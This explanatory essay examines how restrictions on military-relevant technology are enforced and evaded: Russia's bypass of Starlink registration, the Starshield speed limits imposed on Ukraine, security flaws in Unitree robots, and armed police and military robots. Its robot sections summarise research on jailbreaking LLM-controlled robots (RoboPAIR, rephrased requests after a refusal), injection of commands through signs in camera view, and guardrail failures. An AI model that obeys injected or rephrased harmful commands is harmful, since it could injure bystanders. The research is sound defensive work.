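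Ukraine's own fast drones needed an exemption from the speed limit. According to Meduza (2026), they got it through Starshield, the military version of Starlink, which SpaceX provides under US government contracts. The Pentagon had arranged Starshield access for about 3,000 terminals in Ukraine. The February measures thus left Ukraine's fast drones dependent on a service provided through the US government.

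### What the Russian army lost

Some of the strongest evidence of disruption comes from Russia's own supporters. The propagandist Alexander Sladkov wrote that control over the troops had fallen back to the level of 2022, and another pro-war writer reported that most command posts had no video feeds. Such writers did not want to publicize a Ukrainian success, but many were angry with their government and may have exaggerated its failures. A Ukrainian officer near Lyman said in The Kyiv Independent's *'Don't believe in fairy tales'* that Russian drone pilots now had to pass on information by radio, which he could intercept.

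Russia's deputy defence minister, Alexei Krivoruchko, said the cut-off had not affected the "intensity and effectiveness" of the drone troops. Valery Tishkov, the head of military communications, said only individual units had used Starlink, mainly to mislead the enemy. But Rubikon, the Defence Ministry's elite drone unit, stopped posting videos of strikes deep behind Ukrainian lines, which it had published regularly since late 2025.

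Ukraine's General Staff counted 338 combat engagements on 1 February and no more than 200 a day over the following week. This widely used statistic is weaker than it looks. Russia averaged about 180 attacks a day across January and February, so 1 February was unusually violent and the week after it was fairly normal.

Russia also found substitutes quickly. Beskrestnov said that by 9 February it was sending large numbers of terminals for its Yamal and Express satellites to the front. These satellites orbit much higher than Starlink's, which delays the signal, and their terminals need large dishes that can give away a command post. Soldiers complained that setting up the dish required a code they needed the internet to find. For drones, Russia made more use of mesh networks, in which each device relays signals for the others. Many Russian infantry assaults had never depended much on Starlink,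 and fibre-optic drones, which trail a cable, did not need it.

### Did the cut-off win back territory?

In the week after the cut-off, Ukrainian forces carried out their most successful offensive since the summer of 2023. They retook more than 200 square kilometres in the Zaporizhzhia and Dnipropetrovsk regions in less than a week, according to calculations cited by The Insider and based on data from the Institute for the Study of War. The Insider also gives a more conservative estimate of 49 square kilometres for sectors south of Zaporizhzhia and north of Huliaipole.

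The cut-off can't fully explain Ukraine's gains, although NATO officials directly linked the two. Ukraine had moved large forces into the area beforehand. SpaceX cut off Russian units along the entire front, yet OSW describes Russian advances in the same days towards Sloviansk, north of Pokrovsk and inside Kostiantynivka. If losing Starlink had been enough to make Russian defences give way, Ukraine should have gained ground in those places too. Yan Matveyev, a Russian military analyst who lives abroad, said in RFE/RL's *Russia's Starlink Setback* that a breakthrough takes large forces and that Ukraine was short of soldiers. The cut-off most likely made an attack easier where Ukraine already had the troops for one.

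### Buying a place on the register

In mid-February a Russian military blogger told his readers that there was "simply no way of activating" their terminals. Hacking the dish would have helped them little, because the satellites would still not have connected to it unless it could pass for an approved one. Russian handlers found it easier to have a Ukrainian register the terminal.

They recruited through Telegram channels that advertised easy money. In February Ukraine's Security Service, the SBU, detained a couple in Izmail to whom Russian operatives had allegedly offered $30 a terminal. The pair planned to send people with drug addictions to the service centres, according to Moroziuk's *2 Ukrainians detained for registering Starlink terminals for Russian soldiers*. In May the SBU caught a deserter in Kyiv who had been promised $100 to verify a terminal and planned to recruit 20 more people,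 according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Deserter who registered Starlink terminals for Russians detained in Kyiv* (2026). Ukrainian officials also said that Russians had threatened the families of prisoners of war to make them register terminals.

By June, Russian use of Starlink had grown again. 24 Канал's *Зраджують за 100 доларів* (2026) reports that Ukrainian radio monitoring found 54 terminals that Russian drone units may have been using around Rivnopillia, in the Zaporizhzhia sector. Ukrainian forces also intercepted plans to activate 19 more there that month. Registering all 73 at the reported price of $100 each would have cost $7,300.

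An army can easily afford that sum, so price did little to limit this kind of bypass. Under the cost condition, finding a bypass cost Russia almost nothing, and applying it cost about $100 a terminal. The expected loss from prosecution fell almost entirely on the go-betweens, who faced 15 years to life in prison for treason. The limits on Russia were how many people it could recruit and how quickly the SBU caught them.

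In July Ukraine began requiring private owners to show a clerk every terminal they registered, to stop people registering terminals they did not have. Companies had to be more than a year old, where one month had been enough before, according to 24 Канал's *В Украине изменили правила верификации Starlink*. Most companies were still limited to ten terminals.

Prosecutors say a 20-year-old from Odesa got around the new rules by registering more than 100 terminals between August and October with the passport details of people in Mykolaiv, including minors. He received $150 per terminal. UA.News' *Two Ukrainians registered Starlink accounts for Russian military personnel* also describes a man from Dnipro who set up a shell company and registered more than 60 terminals for $200 each. UNN's *In Kyiv, an 18-year-old FSB agent attempted to activate 148 Starlink terminals* reports that the 18-year-old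 had registered 15 terminals and prepared false details for another 133 when the SBU caught him.

The authorities blocked the terminals in these three cases, more than 175 in all. Nobody outside the Russian army knows how many others still work. A false registration could restore only ordinary service, because the 90 km/h limit applied to commercial terminals no matter who had registered them. Russia could therefore buy back connections for its command posts but not for a BM-35 in flight. Prosecutors say that Russian units also used the registered terminals to control attack drones, which a crew can do from a terminal on the ground.

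#### A false activation service

Buying access from strangers is also risky because the seller may be working for the enemy. In February a Ukrainian group called the 256th Cyber Assault Division posed as a service that could reactivate Russian terminals. It asked soldiers for identifying information and the coordinates of their dishes. The group said it had collected 2,420 sets of terminal data and $5,870 in payments, along with the names of 31 Ukrainians willing to register terminals for Russia.

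It passed the data to the Ukrainian authorities so they could have the terminals permanently disabled, and donated the money to a fundraiser for Ukrainian drones. The Kyiv Independent could not independently verify these claims (*Using Starlink ruse, Ukrainian cyber forces trick Russian soldiers into revealing positions*), but The Insider reports that Ukraine's Defence Ministry confirmed the operation. If the count is roughly right, it also undermines Tishkov's claim that only individual units had used Starlink.

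### October 2026: the limit turns on Ukraine

Ukraine had known for years that SpaceX could restrict its access too. In the autumn of 2022 Musk ordered a shutdown during the Ukrainian counteroffensive in the Kherson region, according to Reuters' sources. In early 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company was restricting the use of Starlink to control attack drones. Starshield was supposed to meet that military need, and by the summer of 2026 Ukraine was using it to guide drones against supply lines in occupied territory, sometimes more than 50 in a day. Then the connections began to fail:

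- **14 October:** Starshield terminals in Ukraine lose their connection above about 160 km/h (100 mph). Ukrainian forces received no warning, Beskrestnov says in The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026).
- **15 October:** The threshold drops to 60–80 km/h, Meduza reports. It rises again a day later.
- **24 October:** Ukraine's Defence Ministry announces that terminals are again working at more than 400 km/h.
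- **10 November:** Drone units begin to meet the 160 km/h limit again.
- **27 November:** Military sources say the limit now applies only over Russian-occupied territory, in The Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*.

On the first day of the October limit, recorded hits on Russian equipment were 71 per cent below the previous month's average, according to the Ukrainian monitoring project Oko Gora. One commander said his unit had lost more than $1 million worth of drones on the first night. On the third day of the November restrictions, a Ukrainian official told Ravid that every mission was failing (*Zelensky says Musk-owned satellite system throttled again*, 2026).

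These figures cover the initial disruption, before crews learned to fly more slowly. By late November a drone pilot known as Loza was describing "a gradual loss of efficiency", with more drones needed for each target. Interceptor crews could not adapt by slowing down, because Russia's jet-powered attack drones fly at 300 to 400 km/h, according to Ukrainian military intelligence. An interceptor that loses its link at 160 km/h has little chance of catching one. Short-range drones and terminals on the ground were hardly affected.

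### Who gave the order?

Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the October order came from inside the White House, but they did not say who had made the decision (*Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, The Straits Times, 2026). Days later, sources told the *Wall Street Journal* that Musk had ordered the slowdown (*Musk Ordered Starlink Slowdown That Blindsided Ukraine*, republished by Hindustan Times). The two accounts may be compatible, since one of the *Journal*'s sources said Musk had first spoken to several senior officials, including President Trump. Other officials said he had acted alone.

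Everyone involved publicly denied responsibility. Musk wrote that the US military and ultimately the president decide any limits on Starshield. Trump said he was not responsible and did not think Musk was. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon had given no such directive and pointed to Starlink's terms of service. According to RBC-Ukraine's *SpaceX explains Starshield speed restrictions imposed on Ukraine* (2026), SpaceX told Ukraine that the cause was a technical issue. The company told Axios that nothing had changed.

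A technical fault is an unlikely explanation. LB.ua's *Сибіга* (2026) reports that Ukraine tested its terminals in EU countries and they worked normally there. By late November the limit also seemed to stop at the edge of occupied territory, and a fault would hardly follow a political boundary.

On 22 October, Starshield began to work more normally shortly after Trump phoned Musk and asked him to ease the restrictions, according to US and Ukrainian officials cited in Antena 3's account of a *WSJ* report. This is the best evidence of who could lift the limit. SpaceX apparently operated the control, and the president could get it changed, but the episode doesn't show who originally imposed it.

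The motive is also uncertain. Trump blamed Ukraine's attacks on Russian oil refineries for high fuel prices and had been pressing Ukraine to stop them. But Ukraine did not use Starlink or Starshield for those attacks, because neither works over Russia. If the limit was a response to the refinery attacks, it pressured Ukraine by disrupting other missions, including the defence of its cities.

### Depending on whoever runs the server

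Ukraine asked for the February restrictions and benefited from them, but it never controlled the network that enforced them. Eight months later, the same kind of speed limit that had stopped Russian drones stopped Ukrainian ones. An army would run the same risk if it bought robots or AI services that needed authorization from a company's server to work, even if that control had been built to keep its enemies out.

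Ukraine had fewer ways to get around the Starshield limit than Russia had to get around the register. A register restricts who may connect, so people can evade it by using someone else's name. The Starshield limit restricted what any terminal could do in a given area, so a go-between couldn't help. Switching to another network was slow and expensive because many drones had to go back to their manufacturer for reconfiguration. Some Ukrainian teams have used HiSKY, an Israeli satellite service that also works inside Russia, but it needs specialists on hand and suits only the most valuable missions. The EU does not expect its own satellite network, IRIS², until 2029.

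A restriction is also hard to appeal when nobody admits to imposing it. In October, US Senator Richard Blumenthal opened an inquiry into how SpaceX's service to Ukraine had been degraded without notice. That month, according to Republic World's *Elon Musk Ordered Ukraine's Military Starlink Network Slowdown*, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said Starshield was not available to Ukraine, although the Pentagon had contracted to connect thousands of Ukrainian terminals to it. On 2 December, Rubio said Starlink was working as intended and the Starshield contracts were not final. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said speed limits were still in place.

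Ukrainian manufacturers have started to design drones around the speed limit. TechRadar reports that on 1 December one of them presented the Ptashka-17 Starlink, a satellite-guided strike drone with a top speed of 140 km/h. That is just under the current limit, but on 15 October the drone would have lost its connection at full speed.

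## Legged and humanoid robots: how secure their built-in limits are

Robot dogs and humanoids are more like a DJI drone than a Starlink terminal, because they carry their own computer and battery and can walk without the maker's servers. Most of the public evidence about their security concerns one Chinese company, Unitree, which makes the Go1, Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot-security company Alias Robotics, explains in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are affordable and easy to get. Much less is known about how well expensive robots would withstand the same scrutiny.

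A maker can restrict a walking robot at five layers:

- The firmware and start-up code can reject software that the maker has not signed, as a console does.
- The radio and remote-control links can demand proof that a command comes from the owner.
- The maker's cloud service can record who owns each robot and withhold keys or functions from everyone else.
- The programming interface, which lets customers' own programs move the robot, can be reserved for dearer models.
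- The language model that turns speech into movements can refuse some requests.

Some of these limits keep strangers from taking over a robot, and others keep owners from using their own robot in ways the maker forbids. Security researchers mostly look for takeovers by strangers, but their findings also apply to owners, because a flaw that gives a stranger full control of the operating system gives an owner the same control. The owner can also work on the machine for as long as they like.

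### Locked features on cheaper models

Unitree reserved the official programming kit for the Go1 for the expensive education version, the EDU. Hackaday's *Robodog Goes Free Thanks to Unofficial SDK* (2023) describes how a hobbyist who disliked this restriction wrote a free replacement that also works on the basic models. The replacement can make a Go1 walk or turn, and set the position and torque of each joint. A reader's comment under the article links to a similar jailbreak for the cheaper versions of the Go2.

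Unitree protected the movement limits on its G1 humanoid much more carefully. Software stops the cheaper Air version from performing certain complex movements. The code that enforces these limits is hard to read because it runs on a virtual machine, a simulated processor with about 80 instructions of Unitree's own design. Three researchers, including Shipei Qu of the Chinese security company Darknavy, needed two weeks of intensive work to decipher it, according to *39C3*, heise online's report on their December 2025 talk. They then altered the firmware, unlocked the missing movements and made the robot punch a test dummy hard when it heard a code word.

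Unitree built this lock to separate a cheap product from an expensive one, but breaking it also gave the researchers control over how the robot moves. As with John Deere's repair lock, tying safety limits to a commercial restriction would give people who only want to save money a reason to break both. The search for a way past Unitree's lock also took only two weeks, whereas the Xbox One's protections held for more than twelve years.

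Assessments of the G1's security differ widely. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) gave it a B+. The researchers recovered the key to one of its two layers of encryption but failed in more than 500 attempts to break the other, which is partly tied to the hardware. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) called the robot's security architecture the most mature they had seen in commercial robotics, but also reported that an attacker could gain full control of the robot over Bluetooth. According to the Darknavy team, Unitree put protecting its own intellectual property ahead of its users' security. That would explain both the mature architecture and the Bluetooth vulnerability.

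### Ten flaws in one robot dog

The broadest published audit of a single robot looked at the Go2. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, recorded its radio traffic, took apart its phone app, tested its cloud service and probed its hardware ports. They found ten flaws in three parts of the design:

- Five were in the sensors and control modules. Every Go2 used the same encryption key and the same greeting to set up a connection, so someone who extracted the key once could pose as the official app to any unit. The set-up process exposed Wi-Fi passwords, and the app accepted false servers as genuine. A factory password gave anyone on the robot's network full access to its operating system.
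- Four were in the core components. The language model refused inappropriate requests in English but answered equivalent ones in Chinese. Any malicious app on the owner's phone could send movement commands through Unitree's app. Weak checks in the cloud let attackers register an unclaimed robot as their own, or cancel the real owner's registration.
- One was in the external expansion interfaces. Anyone who could connect a cable could copy all the robot's software and write back an altered version.

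The shared key is a case of "break once, break everywhere". But the last flaw, the Go2's failure to check at start-up that its software came from Unitree, matters most to an owner who wants to remove the maker's limits, because it let the owner replace any restriction that the software enforced. Huang and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly aligned language model could not make up for failures at these lower layers.

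They also argue that the weaknesses are common to walking robots rather than specific to one company. Evidence from one maker's robot can't establish that. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, describes stark differences between manufacturers, and heise online notes that Boston Dynamics has presented a detailed security plan for its robot dog, Spot. But the survey also lists a flaw, rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity, in a control channel that reportedly had neither encryption nor authentication. An attacker on the same network could impersonate the operator's tablet. At least some of the Go2's problems therefore seem to be common.

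### What Unitree repaired, and how fast

Unitree has had to respond several times to flaws in robots it had already sold. In April 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, who had both exposed flaws in DJI drones, revealed that the Go1 came with a hidden remote-access service. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that anyone who found the service's public web interface could see where the robots were and watch their cameras. An attacker could also control any robot whose owner had not changed the default password. Unitree blamed hackers who had illegally obtained a management key, and shut the service down. Makris could not tell whether the company had intended a backdoor or had been careless.

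In September 2025 Makris and Finisterre published a Bluetooth flaw in Unitree's Go2, B2, G1 and H1. NVD's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records that all four shared firmware. An attacker within Bluetooth range could run any command with full privileges, and an infected robot could then infect others nearby. The two researchers had contacted Unitree in May, but the company stopped answering in July. Nine days after they published, it announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon.

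In December, the Darknavy team found that the handheld remote control for Unitree's G1 used a radio link with no encryption and very weak authentication, which let the team steer other people's robots without touching them. Unitree replied that it could fix the flaw only in its next generation of hardware.

By 2026 Unitree was responding better to security researchers. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) recounts how the researcher Olivier Laflamme spent about three months on the G1 and found a way to take full control of any unit within Bluetooth range. The attack worked because Unitree's cloud gave a robot's secret key to any logged-in account without checking that the account owned the robot. Unitree added that check within about two months and paid Laflamme $5,000, and he found the collaboration close to ideal.

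The cloud repair protected owners from strangers, but owners could still break into their own robots. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that on 27 August a G1's owner could still recover the robot's key, and that nobody had confirmed a firmware version that fixed the remaining flaws.

None of this shows that attackers have taken over robots in large numbers. Laflamme tested the spread from robot to robot on two machines in one room. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, a guide from the Prague research institute CIIRC, cautions that nobody has independently replicated the Bluetooth risk at scale across all firmware versions.

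### RoboPAIR and its perfect score

Many newer robots take spoken or typed orders through a large language model, which plans the task and calls functions such as "walk forward" or "sit down". The model's refusals are therefore one of the robot's limits. A University of Pennsylvania team tested how well these refusals held in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024), adapting PAIR, an automated method for jailbreaking chatbots. In PAIR, one language model writes a request, the target replies, and a third model scores the reply from 1 to 10. The first model then receives the score and tries again.

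PAIR tended to produce either text about harmful acts or commands the robot did not have. The team's version, RoboPAIR, gives the attacking model a list of the robot's functions and adds a fourth model that checks whether the robot could run the reply. It stops when both scores reach the maximum or after ten rounds.

The team tried it on three systems. They had full access to Dolphins, a self-driving model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, including its parameters. They knew the design of the Jackal, a wheeled robot from Clearpath Robotics that used OpenAI's GPT-4o as its planner, but could not alter its lower-level controls. Their only access to the Go2 was by speaking to it. The team tried seven harmful tasks on each system, five times each. The table gives the number of successes out of 35.

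| Way of asking | Dolphins | Jackal | Go2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Request repeated with fewer details | 35 | 32 | 34 |
| Fixed jailbreak template | 33 | 30 | 31 |
| PAIR | 9 | 5 | 17 |
| RoboPAIR | 35 | 35 | 35 |

The second row is more important than RoboPAIR's better-known 100 per cent. After a refusal, Robey and colleagues requested the same movements without most of the harmful story, and the systems nearly always complied. The researchers also asked whether an automated attack was necessary.

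The perfect score shows that the models would link harmless movements to a harmful purpose, which is a real failure of their refusals, but not that the robots could carry out complicated attacks. Dolphins only described what a car should do, and on the Go2, "delivering a bomb" meant walking a metre and sitting down. Later researchers who used stricter measures got lower figures. In a 2026 simulation that counted an attack as successful only if the harm occurred, RoboPAIR succeeded 49.7 per cent of the time against GPT-4o without any added protection.

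The Go2's design made obstacle avoidance of little use as a safety limit, because the language model it was supposed to restrain could call a function to switch it off. The researchers got the model to do this, and the robot would then walk into whatever was in front of it.

Qu's *Skynet Starter Kit* describes how the Darknavy team went further with the G1, using a single spoken or typed sentence to jailbreak the robot's language model and then gaining full control of its operating system. On the Xbox One, by contrast, Microsoft had separated the layers so that a break in one did not open the next.

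### Commands written on the wall

RoboPAIR's user has to talk to the robot. *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who cannot speak to the robot, type to it or touch it, but can put up a sign in view of its camera. Robots increasingly use vision-language models, which process images and text together and may treat the words on a sign as an order.

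Their program, Shawshank, uses language models to write short commands and choose where to place them. The researchers tested it in a household simulator, with 3,957 harmful instructions across 544 scenes, and digitally added the text to the camera images. GPT-4o judged whether each attack had succeeded. The attacks succeeded 75 per cent of the time against Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, 59 per cent against GPT-4o, 56 per cent against Gemini 2.0, 32 per cent against DeepSeek-VL2, 30 per cent against GLM-4.5 and 21 per cent against Claude 3.5.

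Unedited harmful instructions succeeded 29 per cent of the time when the researchers gave them to Qwen3-VL directly and 57 per cent when they placed them in the scene. Two existing defences reduced Shawshank's success rate from 75 per cent to only 65 and 52 per cent. Signs could also stop a robot from doing its job, cutting Qwen3-VL's success in planning harmless tasks from 60 to 14 per cent.

All six models are now old, and nobody in the study tested a paper sign on a physical robot, where glare or distance might make it unreadable. But the attack gets around user verification, a common kind of restriction. Even if a maker verifies every customer and operator, the robot may still obey a stranger who has never had an account.

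### Guardrails

A guardrail is a separate program that checks a robot's instructions, plans or actions and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) compared six guardrails on the same simulated household robot. The test used 300 unsafe instructions, disguised by five kinds of attack, and 300 safe ones. With GPT-4o as the planner and no guardrail, 47.7 per cent of the attacks ended in the intended harm, such as a fire.

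The table shows four of the guardrails. "Stepped in" means the guardrail intervened at least once, and the last column compares the time for safe tasks with the unguarded robot's time.

| Guardrail and what it checks | Stepped in during attacks | Stepped in during safe tasks | Attacks ending in harm | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, instruction text | 60.0% | 2.7% | 20.1% | about the same |
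| EMBGuard, text of the plan | 62.0% | 31.1% | 19.6% | about the same |
| AgentSpec, each action | 19.5% | 3.4% | 35.6% | 1.03 times |
| RoboSafe, each action | 92.8% | 91.0% | 5.8% | 4.45 times |

RoboSafe was the best at preventing harm, but the robot completed only 11 per cent of its safe tasks, which would make it useless in a home. It intervened almost as often in safe tasks as in attacks, so it was hardly telling them apart. Llama Guard distinguished them much better, but one attack in five still ended in harm. MADRA, in which several language models debate each instruction, reduced that to 13.4 per cent but made safe tasks take 2.67 times as long.

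When checking plans, Llama Guard missed 44 per cent of attacks if given only the text and 66 per cent if also given the robot's camera image. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary household scenery distracts the guardrail from the threat in the text. This is discouraging because the danger of a movement often depends on what is in the room.

The unguarded robot's figure of 47.7 per cent probably understates the danger from a robot with a better planner. It completed only 65 per cent of its safe tasks, so some attacks presumably failed because it was bad at carrying out tasks. A newer model might refuse harmful requests more often, but it would also be better at carrying out the ones it accepted.

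### Why a robot is harder to restrict than a chatbot

Unlike a request for bomb-making instructions, an order to a robot usually doesn't look suspicious on its own. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "move forward", which is safe in an open space but may be catastrophic near a cliff or a person. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds that small differences in posture, contact or material can make a safe action dangerous, and that a series of individually safe actions can produce an unsafe result. A filter on words misses these dangers. A limit based on sensors can catch some of them, such as a person in the robot's path, but no sensor can detect what is in a parcel the robot is carrying.

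Robots also have to work without a connection. Companies use them to inspect tunnels and substations, and a machine that froze on a staircase whenever it lost its signal would be a hazard. The limits on movement therefore have to be in the robot, where an owner can attack them. As a compromise, a maker could issue a permit that expires after, say, seven days without contact with the server, at which point the robot would stop. An army that captured one could use it for a week, or longer if it could alter the software. Such a permit would not work on the Go2, because anyone with a cable can rewrite its software.

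The same problem affects stolen and resold robots. Unitree links each robot to an account, which could in principle make a stolen one much less useful. But Huang and colleagues found that the cloud accepted the first account to claim a reset robot, and that attackers could cancel the rightful owner's claim. Better checks would fix that, but the maker would still need a way for honest owners to sell their robots.

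An owner may not need the maker's software. The *LeRobot documentation* from Hugging Face, an AI company, explains how to train and run a control program for Unitree's G1 with the company's free tools. A robot running such a program does not have to use Unitree's language model, so that model's refusals have no effect. An owner could go further and replace the main computer while keeping the legs, motors and battery. Unlike a console, which loses most of its value without its maker's software, a robot's frame stays useful under any program that can drive it.

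### Price, spare parts and physical limits

Several things nevertheless make robots harder to misuse on a large scale than drones. The first is price. The Go2 started at $1,600, according to *Unitree Launches Next-Generation Go2 Quadrupedal Robot Platforms, Starting at $1,600*, but Paganini puts the G1 at $20,000, and an equipment page at MIT lists a quote of $60,000 for an EDU version with force-controlled hands. At Paganini's figure, 10,000 G1s would cost $200 million to buy. The Darknavy researchers estimated that Unitree had sold more than 50,000 G1s, while Russian bloggers have claimed eight times as many modified DJI drones.

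Robots also need upkeep. MIT's page lists a two-hour battery for the G1 EDU and between 23 and 43 powered joints, each of which can wear out. A maker that knew the serial number of a stolen or misused robot could refuse to supply parts for it. This would pressure a company with a few robots much more than a state that could buy through resellers or strip some machines to repair others. Right-to-repair rules like those John Deere accepted could also limit a maker's freedom to refuse.

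Makers may be able to trace their robots too. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the G1 sent data from its sensors and software to outside servers every 300 seconds without notifying its operator. A maker could use such a channel to detect that a robot was in a war zone. But secret reporting alarms honest customers, and DJI lost its Ukrainian users' trust in a similar way. Mayoral-Vilches advises customers to keep their robots on isolated networks, which would block the reports.

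Weak motors and low gearing are harder to remove than any of these controls, because no update can make a motor stronger. Speed matters especially, since the energy of a collision rises with the square of the speed. A 35-kilogram G1 that walks into somebody at 2 metres per second delivers at most 70 joules, and at 1 metre per second only 17.5. The limit has to be in the hardware, though. The Darknavy team's punching robot shows what can happen when only software limits a machine capable of more.

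Physical limits can also prevent only some of the harm. Only two of the seven tasks that Robey and colleagues gave the Jackal and the Go2 depended much on force or speed: colliding with a person and knocking shelves onto a person. A slow, weak robot could still carry a bomb, block an emergency exit, look for weapons, enter a forbidden area or secretly watch a room.

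## Robots in police and military hands

In October 2022 six companies published an open letter headed "General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized". They were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. A few people had been showing off improvised weapons on commercial robots, and the companies feared that the public would stop trusting the machines. The full text, which Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022) prints, contains three promises of very different strength:

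- The companies would not weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software for them, and would not support others in doing so.
- "When possible, we will carefully review our customers' intended applications to avoid potential weaponization."
- They would explore technical features that might reduce the risk.

The companies added that they were "not taking issue" with "existing technologies" that governments "use to defend themselves and uphold their laws". This statement covers only weapons that governments already have, and the promise not to arm robots makes no exception for armies, police or other government customers. The words "when possible" leave a bigger gap, because they let each company decide how much checking to do. The letter includes no provision for inspections or penalties.

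Ghost Robotics, an American company that sells robot dogs to armed forces, did not sign. Arms manufacturers have fitted guns to its machines. While the signatories restricted what people could do with their robots, Ghost's chief executive at the time, Jiren Parikh, said the company sold only to the United States and allied governments and would not dictate how they used its robots. An allied army that wanted an armed robot dog therefore already had a willing supplier.

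### What Unitree sold and what others did with it

Armed robots that Unitree made, or appears to have made, have turned up in several countries:

- **2022:** Exhibitors at a Russian arms fair show a robot dog with a grenade launcher. It appears to be a modified Unitree, according to The Independent's *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponise its mechanical humans or dogs*.
- **November 2023:** US Marines test a Unitree robot with a rocket launcher.
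- **May 2024:** Chinese state television shows Unitree's B1 in joint exercises with Cambodia. A soldier says it can replace humans in reconnaissance and strikes.
- **April 2025:** A Chinese military video shows a Go2 firing an automatic rifle, with the maker's logo visible.
- **July 2025:** A vocational college in Chongqing posts pictures of an exercise with two Unitree dogs, one carrying a rifle and the other a rocket launcher.

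Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and security risks, documented the last four. It does not mention guns on the robots in the Cambodian exercise, but the US House Select Committee on the CCP wrote in a 2025 letter that one carried a rifle.

The videos show how people used the robots, but not who supplied them. Unitree says it does not sell to China's military. In August 2025 it added that it had always been a civilian company and that third parties had made all the military modifications, according to ThreatBeat's *The hidden system turning Chinese tech companies into military suppliers*. Kharon could not establish how the army got its robots.

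The American cases make Unitree's explanation more plausible. The Wire China's *While Politicians Fret, Unitree Is Selling Robots Across America* found that the US Army had earmarked more than $60,000 since 2023 for four Unitree dogs from American distributors. If a rival army can buy the robots through a distributor, the Chinese army can surely do the same in China. Unitree has not explained further, but that is not evidence either way. China tightened its rules on what people may publish about the military in March 2025. Austin Wang, a political scientist at RAND, told Kharon that the company could not disclose details without breaking the law.

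The sales records are more damaging. Kharon found that at least eight of Unitree's university customers held licences for classified defence work, and at least five were on US or Canadian export control lists. One customer was North University of China, which is known for weapons research. In documents from December 2022, two months after the open letter, the university gave the purpose of its purchase as "weapon science and technology". That is also the name of an academic discipline in China, so it doesn't prove that anyone meant to arm the robot, but a company carefully reviewing its customers' plans would have had good reason to ask. The evidence shows that Unitree supplied institutions that do weapons research, but not that it armed a robot or sold one to the army.

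Careful review would also be a large job. Unitree sold 33,294 four-legged robots and 5,632 humanoids from 2023 to 2025, according to its prospectus, which China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) summarises. (The humanoid figure makes the Darknavy researchers' estimate of more than 50,000 G1s look far too high.) Boston Dynamics has about 2,000 of its Spot robot dogs in operation worldwide, at $100,000 or more each, so it can afford to speak to every buyer in a way that a company selling cheap robot dogs on Amazon can't.

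A person can mount a rifle on a robot dog without jailbreaking it, because the robot still walks and turns as its maker intended. The security flaws in Unitree's robots therefore matter less for this kind of misuse than for others. In 2022 The Independent found no apparent safeguard against arming the company's robots, only a warning that the warranty did not cover damage from unauthorised modification.

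The US government has responded by restricting Unitree's access to American customers. In June 2026 the Pentagon added the company to its list of Chinese military companies. AP's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and electric car maker BYD as aiding* (2026) reports the Pentagon's stated reason, which was that Unitree had "knowingly received assistance" from the Chinese government through an official designation for innovative smaller firms. The Pentagon did not cite arms sales. The Daily Upside's *Pentagon Blacklists Chinese Tech Giants, Setting Up Potential Restrictions* (2026) explains that the Pentagon may not contract directly with listed companies from 30 June 2026, or buy their products through third parties from 30 June 2027. The second rule will close the distributor route the Army had used.

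In July the US also banned imports of new foreign-made humanoid robots, citing national security (AP, *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security*, 2026). By August Unitree's main North American distributor was planning to build its own robots on Long Island (Ars Technica, *US distributor of China's most popular humanoid robots pivots after US ban*, 2026). These changes do not make it harder for the Chinese army to get robot dogs.

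### Dallas, San Francisco and New York

The best-known killing by a police robot took place in Dallas in July 2016 and involved a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot with no legs or AI. A gunman had killed five police officers and taken cover in a building. After negotiations failed, police attached explosives to the robot, drove it close to him and set them off. The police chief said other options would have exposed officers to grave danger. Radio-Canada's *Boston Dynamics et d'autres entreprises signent une lettre contre l'armement des robots* cites the killing as an example of the improvised weapons that the open letter was about. The officers did not need to bypass any lock, because such robots are built partly to carry explosives.

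A California law that took effect in 2022 requires police to get their elected governing body's approval for a policy on military-style equipment, including ground robots. That November, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 for a policy that would have let police use robots to kill when lives were in imminent danger and other options were inadequate. The police department said it had no plans to arm the robots with guns but might equip them with explosives. After a week of protest, the board reversed itself, banned lethal use for the time being and sent the question back to a committee. Police could still use the robots for other work.

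New York's police department began using an unarmed Spot robot in 2020 and named it Digidog. Critics objected to its cost and its possible use in surveillance, and the department withdrew it in 2021. The protests did not lead to a lasting rule against such robots, however. *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing* (Kelly, 2025) reports that the department later restarted the programme and bought two Spots.

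### How police departments get robots

By late 2025 more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada were using Boston Dynamics' Spot robot. Brendan Schulman, the company's vice president for policy, told Kelly that police interest had surged over the previous two years. Schulman used to work at the drone maker DJI and defended drone geofences after he left.

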